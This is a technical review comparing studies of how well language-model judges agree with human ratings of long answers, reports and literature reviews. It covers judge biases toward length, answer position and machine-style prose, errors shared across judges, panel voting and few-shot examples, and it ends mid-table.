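Xian, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering*, used ratings of single answers instead of comparisons. Seven models, most of them small and open, answered questions from three datasets, and people rated 2,079 of the answers for correctness and informativeness. The researchers calculated the correlation between human ratings and automatic scores for each model's answers. The averages below are unweighted means of those seven correlations, with a GPT-4 model as the judge.

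On ANTIQUE, a set of open-ended questions from Yahoo! Answers, the judge had an average correlation of 0.61 with people, against 0.06 for ROUGE-L. On WikiEval, a set of factual questions about Wikipedia pages, ROUGE-L did better, averaging 0.57 to the judge's 0.48. On ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, GPT-4o averaged 0.41, slightly below the 0.43 for a script that checks whether the expected short answers appear in the text. Claude-3.5 and Gemini-2.0 were lower, at 0.29 and 0.27.

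These results make sense if the judge's advantage depends on how many different answers would be acceptable. Counting matching words works reasonably well when a good answer has to contain particular facts and a reliable reference lists them, but open-ended questions have no such list.

Xian and colleagues report a much higher average correlation for the judge on ANTIQUE, 0.83. This can't be the mean of its correlations for the seven models, because the highest of those is 0.75. It probably comes from pooling all the answers. If so, it also reflects how well the judge separates weaker models from stronger ones, which is easier than telling apart two answers from the same model.

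### Research questions and literature reviews

Judges matched people least closely on specialist material, among the tests that involve choosing between two answers and that ignore or soften ties. In SciArena, by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, the two models answering a question receive the same passages, up to 30, from the scientific literature. The platform tells the models to avoid formatting such as bold text and bullet points, and another model then makes the answers' style more uniform. The initial voters were 102 researchers, each with at least two peer-reviewed papers. About a third of the questions call for an explanation of a concept, and about half concern the state of a field or its open problems.

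The top three of the 13 models tested on SciArena-Eval were o3 at 65.1%, o4-mini at 64.8% and GPT-5 with high reasoning effort at 63.2%. Llama-4-Maverick scored lowest, at 57.5%. With 2,000 comparisons, each figure has a margin of error of about two points, so the order of the top three could easily be due to chance.

The judges' low scores may be partly due to missing information. Researchers tended to prefer answers whose citations supported the claims, and to mark down those with irrelevant or contradictory citations. The judge's prompt contained the question and the two answers but not the cited passages, so the judge had to infer whether a paper supported a claim from the wording or from what it learned in training. Researchers who know the literature can more easily spot a bad citation.

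Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested judges on whole literature reviews in *LitReview Arena*. They took topics from well-cited surveys of artificial intelligence and recruited 105 researchers who had written papers in the field. Each researcher compared two anonymous drafts on a familiar topic. Some drafts came from people, some from language models working alone and some from systems that search the literature first. The researchers chose draft A, draft B, a tie or "both bad" on five questions: coverage of the literature, support for claims, structure, suggestions for further research, and overall usefulness as a starting point.

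The judge was Qwen3-235B, an open model from July 2025, with a minimal prompt and no examples. It had to pick a winner for all 500 pairs in the test and received half credit when the researchers had not picked a winner. On overall usefulness it scored 60.6%, while two experts agreed with each other 86.1% of the time.

The gap was very different on the other four questions. On coverage, the judge scored 58.6%, while experts agreed 83.3% of the time. On support for claims, the figures were almost identical, at 55.4% and 55.6%. On research suggestions, the judge scored 62.0%, which was above the experts' 55.6% and was its highest accuracy on any of the five questions. Zhao, Chen and colleagues nevertheless describe suggestions as one of the judge's weak points, and its ranking of systems on that question did correlate poorly with the experts' ranking. When experts agree so little on individual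 drafts, their votes can't show much about whether the judge is competent. The figures for coverage and overall usefulness are stronger evidence against the judge, because the experts largely agreed on those questions.

### Documents of thousands of words

LongJudgeBench, published in June 2026, has the longest answers of the seven tests. Chen and colleagues brought together six datasets:

- DeepResearch Bench has 200 research reports in Chinese. Three experts scored each one.
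- RealDeepResearch, which the team made themselves, has 640 reports in Chinese and English with their original tables and layout. Two annotators scored each one, and a third stepped in when they differed widely.
- SurGE has 164 surveys of computer science topics, ranked by pairs of experts.
- WritingPreferenceBench has 263 pairs of stories, poems, adverts and other creative pieces, with labels from professional writing evaluators.
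- MA has 90 comparisons of medical reviews. Eight graduate students with a background in medicine or biology judged each of them for insight.
- VerifyBench has 316 chains of reasoning, which the judge marks as reaching a correct or an incorrect answer.

The team tested seven models, one of them both with and without its thinking mode, under four kinds of prompt. Mean accuracy over these 32 configurations was 56.4%, and only 12 exceeded 60%. The most accurate was Qwen3-Max with a reference answer, at 67.4%. Averages for prompts with reference answers exclude creative writing, which has no suitable ones.

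Qwen3-Max's 67.4% average somewhat overstates its agreement with human preferences because it includes VerifyBench, which tests whether a judge can tell if an answer is correct. The judge mostly has to check whether the answer matches a correct reference, and Qwen3-Max scored 82.9%. Without VerifyBench, its average would be 64.3%, close to o3's score on SciArena-Eval.

Other scores make the judges look worse than they are. On RealDeepResearch, judges with neither a rubric nor a reference averaged 41.8%. This isn't directly comparable to the 50% that guessing would give, because the judge scored each report separately and the benchmark's exact-match rule counted a tie as wrong unless the human scores were also tied. Qwen3-Max had an accuracy of 42.8% on these reports but a correlation of 0.35 with the human ranking, which would be very unlikely if it were doing worse than chance. The benchmark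 also counts a refusal, or a prompt too long for the model, as a wrong verdict.

Human experts often disagreed in at least one of the datasets, DeepResearch Bench, where their agreement rate was 68.4%. Judges with a rubric averaged 70.8% accuracy there, but they had an easier target, because the label is the average of three experts' scores. Even so, this is the only part of LongJudgeBench where the judges' accuracy looks reasonable by human standards.

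### Accuracy does not simply fall with length

Chen and colleagues tested whether judges are less accurate on longer answers, as one would expect because there is more to misread. They sorted each dataset by length, divided it into four equal groups and measured the accuracy of four of the stronger judges (Qwen3-Max, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.1 and Kimi-K2.6) in each group. The judges had no rubric or reference.

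The judges' accuracy generally declined with answer length on RealDeepResearch, SurGE and VerifyBench. On DeepResearch Bench, all four judges did better on the second-shortest group than on either the shortest or the longest. Accuracy did not decline with length on creative writing, and some judges were more accurate on the longer pieces. On the medical reviews, accuracy rose with length for some judges and fell for others.

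Even the decline on SurGE may not be an effect of length. Each SurGE topic has four surveys: one by human authors (about 23,000 tokens on average), two from more elaborate automated systems (42,000 and 47,000), and one from a basic system (2,200). The shortest pairs therefore mostly include the basic system's survey, which is probably easy to recognize as the weakest. The longest pairs compare surveys from the two more elaborate systems, and a judge could find those pairs harder simply because the surveys are closer in quality.

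Differences between the datasets also suggest that agreement depends more on the gap in quality between two answers than on their length. The same four judges averaged 74% on the content of SurGE's surveys, the longest documents in the benchmark, but 58% on creative writing, where pieces average about 3,500 tokens. The creative writing comes from WritingPreferenceBench, which excludes pieces with objective faults and matches the two pieces in each pair for length, so the judges had to predict which style people would like better.

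A prompt with several long documents, a rubric and a reference can exceed the amount of text a model accepts, in which case the model gives no verdict. Chen and colleagues found such failures in only a few combinations of model, dataset and prompt. Developers can detect these failures, unlike wrong verdicts.

Whether people prefer the longer of two answers depends on the material. The experts in the 2023 study usually did. In LFQA-E, with ties removed, the longer answer won 57% of the Chinese comparisons but 43% of the English ones. A judge that tends to favor longer answers would therefore agree with people more on some tests than on others.

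### The seven tests compared

The table gives the leading judge in each test. Percentages measure agreement with the human label. The last column shows how well people did, where a comparable figure exists.

| Test | Answers | Human labels | Size | Leading judge | Judge's score | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, 2023 | Reddit and GPT-3 answers, mostly a few paragraphs | Experts in seven fields | 129 pairs | Fine-tuned GPT-3 | 69% | 80% |
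| LFQA-E (Fan and colleagues), 2024, later revised | Exam, Reddit and model answers, a few paragraphs at most | Annotators with relevant backgrounds, ties allowed | 7,323 pairs | GPT-5 with a reference | 62.5% | 73–80% |
| Xian and colleagues, 2025 | Paragraph-length answers from seven models | Ratings of single answers | 2,079 answers | GPT-4 | Correlation of 0.41 to 0.61 | – |
| SciArena-Eval (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues), 2025 | Long answers with citations | Researchers, ties removed | 2,000 pairs | o3 | 65.1% | 82% |
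| LFQA-HP-1M (Jahan and colleagues), 2026 | Multi-sentence answers from forums and chatbots | About 70% inferred from forum votes | 761 to 1,416 pairs | GPT-4o | 69.4% (69.8% with a rubric) | – |
| LongJudgeBench (Chen and colleagues), 2026 | Reports, surveys and stories averaging 9,250 tokens | Experts and graduate students | 1,944 items | Qwen3-Max with a reference | 67.4% | 68% on one dataset |
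| LitReview Arena (Zhao, Chen and colleagues), 2026 | Drafts of literature reviews | Researchers, half credit for ties | 500 pairs | Qwen3-235B | 60.6% | 86% |

Every judge in the table was available by June 2026, so the scores don't directly measure the best models of December 2026. The scores also can't be used to rank the judges, because no two tests used the same material and rules.

### Why the scores are below 80%

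Human disagreement doesn't appear to explain why judges match people less often on long answers. If people disagreed more about long answers, any judge would have noisier labels to match, but experts agreed with one another about as often in the 2023 study and in SciArena as people did on MT-Bench, and more often in LitReview Arena. These rates don't all treat ties in the same way, but the differences between them are far too small to explain a drop of 15 or 20 points in the judges' scores.

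A better explanation is that many of the answers are closer in quality. Even on MT-Bench, GPT-4 agreed with people only about 70% of the time when the models were evenly matched. Fan and colleagues deliberately chose close pairs. In SciArena, the answers are close because the competing models are similar in quality. By its published ratings, the model ranked 10th of 38 would beat the model ranked 29th only about 61% of the time. For tests like these, MT-Bench's 70% is a fairer comparison than its 80% or 85%.

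How a benchmark treats ties also affects the agreement it reports. MT-Bench's 85% figure excludes pairs on which GPT-4 changed its verdict, which are likely to be the hardest ones. SciArena-Eval does not exclude such pairs. In LFQA-E, having to recognize ties lowered GPT-4o's score by about six points.

Expert subject matter probably lowers scores too, but the evidence is indirect. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues point out that similar judges exceed 70% on general-purpose tests. On the medical reviews in LongJudgeBench, the average over all configurations was 49.8%. But the subject isn't the only difference in either comparison. For example, the medical reviews came from systems that shared many components, so they may also have been unusually alike. A clean test would need pairs from several subjects with the same gap in quality.

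Judges have to predict different preferences depending on who labeled the answers. Xu and colleagues read 50 explanations by experts and 50 by crowd workers from an earlier study. Experts mentioned factual accuracy in 36 of theirs and crowd workers in 20, although the two groups had judged different questions. In the forum-based LFQA-HP-1M, factuality carried almost no weight in predicting the preferred answer. The researchers who voted on SciArena also favored longer answers less than Chatbot Arena's users did. A judge that rewards clear, thorough-looking prose will therefore match forum voters more often than it matches specialists who check the claims.

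These factors don't explain very well why the judge in LitReview Arena had the lowest score in the table. The drafts there differed widely in quality, the experts agreed on overall usefulness, and the judge got half credit for ties. The published ratings suggest that the more specific cause was the human drafts, which the experts ranked first of ten and the judge ranked eighth. For the nine AI systems alone, the judge's ranking was almost the same as the experts', with a rank correlation of 0.97.

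We can roughly estimate how much this error could matter. Human drafts appeared in about 30% of the matches, and experts preferred them in 77% of those that had a winner. Suppose the 500 test pairs had the same mix, and the judge agreed with experts on 25% to 40% of the pairs with a human draft. To reach 60.6% overall, it would need to agree with them on roughly 70% to 76% of the remaining pairs, where both reviews were AI-written. That would be slightly above the 70% agreement GPT-4 reached on evenly matched answers in MT-Bench.

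## Which errors judges make, and which they share

An agreement rate shows how often a judge departs from human preference, but not why, or whether a different model would make the same mistake. Some errors are close to random, and averaging several verdicts reduces them. Others appear in models from different companies, and averaging doesn't remove them.

### Thorough answers that miss the question

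A long report can cover a topic in depth and still not answer the user's question. In one LongJudgeBench case that Chen and colleagues describe, a user asks how to simulate an external electric field in Gaussian, a quantum chemistry program, for a single-atom catalyst when the molecule's orientation is uncertain. The hard part is deciding which way the field should point. The report is about 12,000 tokens long, explains Gaussian's field commands and discusses VASP, another simulation program, but has only a few sentences on orientation. Qwen3-Max scored it 9.26, while people scored it 5.87.

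Omissions are probably harder for a judge to catch than mistakes, because nothing in the text points to them. The judge must work out what a good answer needs and then check whether the report contains it. Fan and colleagues found a related weakness when they read the outputs of judges in LFQA-E, where the answers are much shorter. The two most common faults in DeepSeek-V3 and o1-mini were failing to pick out an answer's key points and failing to mark it down for irrelevant or incorrect material. Both judges had a reference answer, so a lack of knowledge can't be the only cause.

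In another LongJudgeBench case, Qwen3-Max confused two technical concepts with similar names. A user asked about the implementation of Streamable HTTP, which Anthropic had recently released as a way for AI applications to exchange messages with outside tools. The answer, about 14,000 tokens long, mostly described ordinary streaming in Anthropic's Messages API, which sends a model's reply piece by piece. Qwen3-Max scored the answer 8.85, while people scored it 5.37. Streamable HTTP was new, so the judge may have seen little or nothing about it in training.

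Chen and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations, so the cases don't show how common such errors are. The gaps between the judge's scores and people's scores are almost the same size, 3.4 and 3.5 points, so the judge might simply score every report too high. But its ranking of the reports in RealDeepResearch correlated only weakly with the human ranking, so scoring every report too high is unlikely to be the whole problem.

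### Length and spelling

In the LFQA-HP-1M test set, GPT-4o disagreed with the human label 419 times. Jahan and colleagues found that in 248 of these cases (59%), it chose the longer answer when people had preferred the shorter one. Gemini-2.5-flash did the same in 248 of its 432 errors (57%). Llama-4-Scout did so in 232 of its 431 errors (54%), which is close enough to half that it could be due to chance.

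These percentages are hard to interpret alone, because people often favor longer answers too. The experts in the 2023 study by Xu and colleagues chose the longer answer 68% of the time. If people prefer the longer answer in 60% of pairs, a judge whose errors are unrelated to length will pick the longer answer in 40% of its errors. The 59% for GPT-4o would then reflect a stronger bias toward longer answers than it appears to.

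Subtracting the errors in one direction from those in the other avoids this problem. GPT-4o wrongly chose the longer answer 248 times and the shorter one 171 times, a difference of 77. The test set has roughly 1,370 pairs, so GPT-4o picked the longer answer about 5.6 percentage points more often than people did. The difference was about 4.7 points for Gemini-2.5-flash and 2.4 for Llama-4-Scout. If GPT-4o had made only 171 errors in each direction, its agreement would have been about 75% instead of 69%. Length bias therefore explains a fairly small part of the disagreement between judges and people on this data.

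Jahan and colleagues also tested whether minor changes in wording affect GPT-4o's verdicts. They used one program to replace important words with synonyms and another to insert, delete or swap letters in them. Both programs looked for changes that would mislead a small classifier, and the researchers then gave the altered answers to GPT-4o. Synonyms reduced its accuracy by a relative 2.6%, and misspellings reduced it by a relative 10.7%, from about 69% to about 62%.

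The drop from misspellings may not be an error, because the human labels came from people who read the original text, and they might also have rated an answer full of typing mistakes lower. Synonyms are a fairer test because they should barely change quality, and their effect was small.

### Position

Chen and colleagues measured position bias by showing judges each pair of answers in both orders and counting how often a judge picked the same position twice, and so chose a different answer each time. The judges had no rubric or reference. The table gives these reversal rates for creative writing and medical reviews.

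| Judge | Reversals, medical reviews | Reversals, creative writing | Accuracy, creative writing | Accuracy on creative pairs without a reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.6 | 23.3% | 10.6% | 55.9% | 57% |
| Qwen3-32B, no thinking | 21.1% | 16.0% | 61.6% | 64% |
| GLM-5.1 | 33.3% | 17.9% | 59.1% | 61% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 37.8% | 21.3% | 63.9% | 68% |
| Qwen3-Max | 38.9% | 43.0% | 58.8% | 65% |
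| GPT-5.2 | 55.6% | 46.0% | 52.7% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 45.6% | 62.0% | 58.4% | 72% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.9% | 78.7% | 51.1% | 55% |

The last column is a calculation from the two before it. A judge that reverses its verdict is right in one order and wrong in the other, so it scores exactly 50% on those pairs. If *r* is the reversal rate and *c* is the accuracy on the remaining pairs, then:

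$$\text{accuracy} = (1 - r)\,c + \frac{r}{2}, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad c = \frac{\text{accuracy} - r/2}{1 - r}$$

A judge choosing at random would pick the same position twice in half of the pairs. GPT-4o-mini did so in 78.7%, so position must have decided many of its verdicts. A low reversal rate does not guarantee agreement with people. Kimi-K2.6 was the most stable judge, but it agreed with people on only 57% of the pairs where it kept its choice. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reversed itself on most pairs but agreed with people on about 72% of the others, although that figure rests on only about 100 pairs and has a margin of error of nine points.

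Newer judges also give inconsistent verdicts when the order of the answers changes. *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on pairs of answers that differ only in where an advertisement appears. The typical answer has 194 words, much shorter than a research report. Annotators and judges compared each pair on six questions and could declare a tie. When the order changed, the judges gave inconsistent verdicts in 31% of cases on average, and the most stable one, Grok 4.1, did so in 24%.

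The failures were most common on questions that gave judges the least basis for choosing. When the question was which advertisement was easier to notice, the average failure rate was 22% for advertisements with a "sponsored" label and 28% for those without one. When it was which advertisement the reader would be more likely to click, the rates were 42% and 44%. Position probably matters most when a judge has no strong reason to prefer either answer.

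Some reversals reflect a consistent lean towards one position, and others are closer to noise. In overall preference, six of the eight judges leaned towards the second answer and Llama 4 Maverick leaned towards the first. GPT-5.4 had no clear lean, but its verdicts still did not match in 13% of the comparisons with labels and 23% of those without.

Both kinds of reversal can occur with little change in accuracy. When Jahan and colleagues swapped the answers, GPT-4o's accuracy changed by only half a point, and the other two judges lost about two points each. If people prefer answer A as often as answer B, a judge that leans towards A gains roughly as much accuracy on the pairs where people prefer A as it loses on the pairs where they prefer B. A large share of its verdicts could therefore change while its accuracy stayed the same.

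### Reluctance to call a tie

Judges rarely declare a tie when people do. In LFQA-E, GPT-4o was the best at recognizing ties but still missed most of them, and DeepSeek-V3 found only 1.8% of the English ones. Fan and colleagues concluded from the judges' outputs that the models tended to avoid calling two answers equal.

Judges miss most ties even with explicit instructions on when to declare them. The *LLMAdBench* prompt includes an instruction to choose a tie whenever the judge is uncertain or the difference is minor, but GPT-5.4 still found less than 4% of the ties that people declared. The best judges found 28% when the advertisements had labels and 38% when they didn't.

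Judges may find it easier to recognize that two answers are the same than that two different answers are equally good. One question asked which version of an answer better preserved its usefulness apart from the advertisement. The versions were identical except for the advertisements, and when these had no labels, Gemini 3.1 Pro called 91% of the comparisons a tie. When judges were asked which version they preferred overall, none called more than 5% a tie. GPT-5.4 declared very few ties on either question, so the pattern doesn't hold for every model.

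### Contradictory choices

A judge's choices can also contradict one another across three answers. If it prefers A to B and B to C, it should prefer A to C. Jahan and colleagues checked the third comparison whenever the first two formed such a chain. Choosing at random would produce a contradiction in half of these cases. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 4.7% of them, Llama-4-Scout in 12.2% and Gemini-2.5-flash in 15.3%.

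No ranking of the three answers can match all three choices in such a cycle, so at least one choice must be wrong. For Gemini-2.5-flash, this guarantees errors in only about 5% of the verdicts involved, while the judge disagreed with people on 32% of the test pairs. Avoiding cycles is also weak evidence that a judge is accurate, because a judge that always chose the longer answer would avoid them too.

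Wang, Song and colleagues (*TrustJudge*, 2025) used a broader definition of contradiction that includes ties. Under this definition, a judge also contradicts itself if it says that A ties with B and B ties with C, but that A beats C. They sampled answers to questions from MT-Bench and another chatbot test, and checked them in groups of four or five. With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, 15.2% of groups contained a contradiction, and most of the contradictions involved ties.

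Some of these contradictions may not be errors. If A is slightly better than B, and B slightly better than C, both differences can be too small to notice while the gap between A and C is clear. The procedure also creates some ties. The baseline that Wang and colleagues tested follows MT-Bench and records a tie when the verdict changes with the order of the answers, so position bias can show up as a contradiction about ties.

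The proposed solution breaks ties with the judge's probabilities, for example by adding up the probability of each outcome over both orders. This cut the share of groups with contradictions to 4.4%. Agreement with the reference labels improved by about 1 to 7 points, depending on the judge, so most of the disagreement with people evidently had causes other than these contradictions.

Wang and colleagues also found that Llama-3.1-70B's scores conflicted with its direct comparisons in 23% of pairs. These conflicts include pairs where both answers got the same score but one won the comparison, which is common on a five-point scale. Averaging over the probabilities of a finer scale reduced conflicts to 15% of pairs. A judge's measured agreement can therefore depend on whether researchers asked it for scores or choices.

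### Machine prose over human prose

The largest reversal concerns human writing. Zhao, Chen and colleagues calculated Elo ratings in LitReview Arena from the experts' votes and again from the verdicts of Qwen3-235B. The experts' votes put human drafts first on overall usefulness, with a rating of 1669. GPT-5.2 came second with 1449, a gap that implies the human draft would win about 78% of the time. The judge's verdicts produced a rating of 2490 for GPT-5.2 and 310 for human drafts, which placed them ahead of only GLM 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. That 2,180-point gap implies the human draft would almost never beat GPT-5.2.

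Human drafts came eighth of ten on all five questions, including coverage of the literature, where the judge's ranking of systems was closest to the experts'. On overall usefulness, the correlation between the two published rankings is 0.64, or 0.97 without the human drafts. The paper reports a correlation of 0.47, perhaps because it used only the 500 test pairs.

Zhao, Chen and colleagues conclude that the judge mistakes model-like fluency for quality. That fits the results, but a ranking can't show which feature of the human drafts led the judge to rank them lower. The human drafts may also have differed from the machine drafts in length, formatting or handling of citations. A more direct test would be to have a model rewrite the human drafts in its own style without changing their content, and see whether the judge's verdicts changed.

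Favoritism towards a judge's own model family doesn't explain the result. Qwen3-235B ranked its own drafts fifth and the experts ranked them seventh, a small difference next to the treatment of human drafts. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* tested for favoritism using health questions answered by three models, two of which came from the same families as some of the judges. Those judges rated their own family's answers about the same as the other judges did.

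### When two judges make the same mistake

Results from LitReview Arena also suggest that judges share errors. Qwen3-235B matched the experts on 60.6% of pairs. If a second judge were equally accurate and its errors were independent, the two would agree on about 52% of pairs (0.606² + 0.394²). Zhao, Chen and colleagues found that Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.2 agreed on 74.7%.

The 52% figure is calculated as if both judges were equally accurate, but the conclusion doesn't depend on that. Even if DeepSeek-V3.2 had matched the experts every time, it would have agreed with Qwen3-235B on only 60.6% of pairs. Differences in difficulty can't explain the result either. If both judges always got the easy pairs right and guessed on the hard ones, they would still agree on just 60.6% of pairs, and that is the maximum as long as neither judge is wrong more often than right on any pair. For the judges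 to agree 74.7% of the time, they must on some pairs favor the answer that experts rejected.

Ties complicate this argument, because two judges can agree on a pair that experts called a tie without either being wrong. But ties could explain the whole difference only if they made up at least 28% of the sample and the judges agreed on all of them.

If DeepSeek-V3.2 was about as accurate as Qwen3-235B, the two were both wrong on about 27% of pairs, compared with the 16% expected if their errors were independent. Human drafts appeared in roughly 30% of matches, so a shared tendency to rate them low could explain most of the joint errors. But the published ranking that puts human drafts eighth comes from Qwen3-235B alone, so it doesn't show whether DeepSeek-V3.2 also rated them low.

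*LLMAdBench* has a clearer example of a preference that many judges share and people don't. When advertisements had no label, people preferred them late in the answer, while seven of the eight judges preferred them after it. When advertisements were labeled, people also preferred them after the answer, but the judges favored that position much more strongly. Ai and colleagues fitted a statistical model that divides a total preference of 1 among the four possible positions. For labeled advertisements, the position after the answer received 0.36 from people and 0.85 from Claude Opus 4.6.

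### Shared insight or shared taste

Judges may agree closely because they all recognize good answers or because they share errors. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* separates these explanations by comparing the correlations between pairs of judges, between pairs of people, and between judges and people. If judges and people all measure the same quality with independent noise, the correlation between judges and people should be about as high as expected from the other two.

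The main data are 1,182 answers to questions about health, finance and everyday life in eight Indian languages. Three people and five LLM judges scored each answer for task quality, hallucinations and linguistic acceptability. Task quality covers requirements that a reader can check. The paper treats the other two rubrics as subjective.

| Rubric | Two judges | Two people | Judge and person | Correlation with noise removed |
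|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.83 |
| Hallucinations | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.58 |

On the two subjective rubrics, judges agreed with one another about as well as people did, but much less well with people. The last column applies a standard correction for noise to the paper's figures:

$$\rho = \frac{r_{JH}}{\sqrt{r_{JJ}\; r_{HH}}}$$

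Here *r* is the average correlation between two raters, with J for judge and H for human. The result estimates how closely the judges' shared view would match people's if random differences between individuals disappeared. It would be 1 if both groups were measuring the same thing. On linguistic acceptability it is 0.58, which means that much of the judges' shared view on that task differs from people's.

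The paper presents the comparison in terms of angles. It subtracts each rater's average from that rater's scores and treats the result as a vector, with one coordinate per answer. The angle between two raters is then:

$$\theta = \arccos |r|$$

The angle between two raters is 0° when their scores are perfectly correlated and 90° when their scores are unrelated. To compare judges fairly with people, the researchers hold out one person and measure that person and each judge against the average of the other two. On task quality, the held-out person is at 56.4° and the average judge is at 60.7°. The difference is larger on hallucinations (63.8° for the person and 73.1° for the judge) and on linguistic acceptability (64.4° and 75.4°).

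These results may not apply everywhere. Only one rubric is checkable, so something else about it could explain the better match. The gap also varies by language. In Bengali, the judges' correlation with each other was 0.227 higher than their correlation with people, but in Telugu it was only 0.005 higher.

A second dataset has 2,430 pairwise comparisons of answers to health questions. Judges agreed with one another with a kappa of 0.445, but with people the kappa was only 0.128. The dataset merges the labels of 15 annotators without recording who gave which, so we can't measure how well the annotators agreed with one another. If they disagreed a lot, noisy labels would explain part of the low kappa between judges and people.

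### Why a vote may not help

The usual argument for a panel of judges assumes independent errors. If nine judges are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right whenever at least five of them are:

$$P(\text{majority right}) = \sum_{k=5}^{9} \binom{9}{k}\, 0.6^k\, 0.4^{9-k} \approx 0.73$$

Shared errors can make a majority vote less accurate than a single judge, as an invented example shows. Suppose each of nine judges has a 90% chance of being right on each pair in one half of the data, but only a 30% chance in the other half, where the same feature tends to mislead all nine. Each judge is right 60% of the time overall. A majority vote is almost always right on the first half but right on only about 10% of the second, which gives about 55% overall. Two of these judges would agree on 70% of pairs, not far from the 75% in LitReview Arena.

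Ai and colleagues took a majority vote of their eight judges. When the advertisements had labels, the vote matched people's three-way choices 47.9% of the time, compared with 48.1% for the best single judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Without labels, the vote scored 50.4% and the best judge, GPT-5.4, scored 50.3%. Both differences are well within the margin of error of about 1.6 points.

Eight judges with the same average accuracy but independent errors would have done much better. Their majority vote would have been right about 62% of the time with labels and 66% without, if every comparison were equally hard and the wrong votes split evenly between the other two options. Real comparisons don't meet those assumptions. For example, all eight judges missed most of the human ties, and a majority vote can't recover a tie that few judges declare. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on the human labels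 beat the panel's vote in both conditions, so the human choices contained a pattern that the panel missed.

### When a panel does help

Averaging scores worked better in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, although the paper raises doubts about panels. The table converts the paper's average angles into approximate correlations with the average of two people's scores.

| Rubric | One judge | Average of five judges | One held-out person |
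|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| Hallucinations | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.43 |

All three improvements are substantial. On task quality, the average of two judges did better than the held-out person. On the other rubrics, five judges fell short, and the paper estimates that even an unlimited number of similar judges would fall slightly short. That estimate is uncertain for hallucinations, because the projected limit is less than one degree from the human figure and is extrapolated from the gains from five judges. The table compares a panel of judges with one person. Averaging several people's ratings would reduce noise too, so matching one person doesn't show that the judges are as good as a group of annotators.

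The results may differ from those in *LLMAdBench* because individual judges in the Indian-language data had more random noise. Their scores correlated only moderately with one another, so averaging could remove a lot of it. Scores also preserve more information than votes, because a judge with a strong preference counts for more than one that is nearly indifferent.

Even the *LLMAdBench* vote beat the average judge, by 1.4 points with labels and 1.8 without. A developer with no human labels can't tell which judge is best and might pick a weaker one. A panel offers some protection against that, though it requires running eight models instead of one. Six of the eight judges leaned towards the second answer, so showing every judge the same order would bias the vote the same way. Showing each judge both orders would largely cancel this bias.

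Choosing judges from different companies may not make their errors independent. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, the judges in each of the three most similar pairs on the health questions came from different companies. In *LLMAdBench*, the models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Moonshot generally agreed more with one another than with the other three. Fan and colleagues found much lower agreement between evaluation methods on LFQA-E, but those methods included ROUGE and models trained specifically for grading, which may make different errors from a prompted chatbot. A developer with even a modest set of human labels can check how often two candidate judges are wrong on the same pairs of answers, and choose accurate judges that rarely make the same errors.

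## What fixed or random in-context examples do to a judge

Different judges share many errors, so adding more judges often fails to correct them. In-context examples give a judge a record of what people chose, which another judge can't provide. A developer can put the same few examples in every prompt (fixed examples) or draw them from a pool of graded cases each time (random examples). Zhao, Chen and colleagues used random examples in LitReview Arena as a control for examples chosen to match the case. In the experiments so far, fixed and random examples often changed how a judge used its labels or scale, but raised its agreement with people much less reliably.

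### What an example can teach

Suppose the question in a pairwise example is why bread goes stale. Answer A is long and wrongly claims that bread only dries out. Answer B is short and correctly explains that the starch recrystallizes. The human verdict is B.

The output format is the easiest thing for a judge to learn, because every example repeats it. From several examples, the judge can also estimate how often people choose each label. In pointwise judging, it can learn how people use the scale, such as whether 7 out of 10 is a good score or a mediocre one. The raters' criterion is harder to learn, because an example like the bread one fits a preference for accuracy and a preference for short answers equally well.

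A weak judge can score much higher just by learning the output format. When Zheng and colleagues used Vicuna-13B as a judge in 2023, 22.5% of its verdicts under the default prompt were unreadable, often because it wrote a sentence such as "Answer A is better than answer B" instead of the required code. Fan and colleagues told two small judges to put their verdict between a pair of tags. On the English part of LFQA-E, this instruction raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct from 49.6% to 59.7%, and that of the 7B version from 53.3% to 60.6%. Since the instruction contains nothing about what people prefer, an example that demonstrates the format could produce a similar gain without teaching the judge anything about quality. Larger models follow format instructions more reliably, so they have less to gain.

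### How much a few verdicts reveal

Information theory puts a limit on what a judge can learn about the raters' criterion from verdicts alone. One bit is the information in the result of a fair coin toss. If a rater matches the majority view with probability *a*, a single A-or-B label carries at most this many bits about the criterion behind that view:

$$I \le 1 - H(a), \qquad H(a) = -a\log_2 a - (1-a)\log_2(1-a)$$

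If *a* is 0.9, as estimated for SciArena's experts, *H* is 0.47 and each label carries at most 0.53 bits. Four labels carry at most 2.1 bits, enough to pick out one of about four equally likely criteria.

Most real examples carry less information because the judge could already have predicted the verdict. If the judge would have given the preferred answer an 80% chance of winning, the limit falls to *H*(0.8) − *H*(0.9), or 0.25 bits. Examples in which one answer is clearly better therefore give the judge almost no information about the criterion, although they still show the format.

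Random examples can also suggest the wrong criterion. The experts in the 2023 study by Xu and colleagues preferred the longer answer 68% of the time. If a developer draws four of the experts' comparisons at random, the longer answer wins all four about 21% of the time (0.68⁴). A judge given such a prompt could reasonably infer that the experts simply prefer longer answers.

A label is more reliable when several raters agreed on it, but even a label with no noise carries at most one bit. A written reason can carry more. For example, "I chose B because A is wrong about the cause" gives the judge a criterion that would take many bare verdicts to establish.

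### The MT-Bench trial

The earliest of these experiments showed the clearest effect on position bias. Zheng and colleagues called GPT-3.5 twice on each of the 80 first-turn MT-Bench questions to get two similar answers, then asked three judge models from 2023 to compare them in both orders. The prompts had either no examples or the same three examples, one where answer A won, one where B won and one where they tied.

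| Judge | Examples | Consistent across orders | Favored the first answer | Favored the second answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | None | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% |
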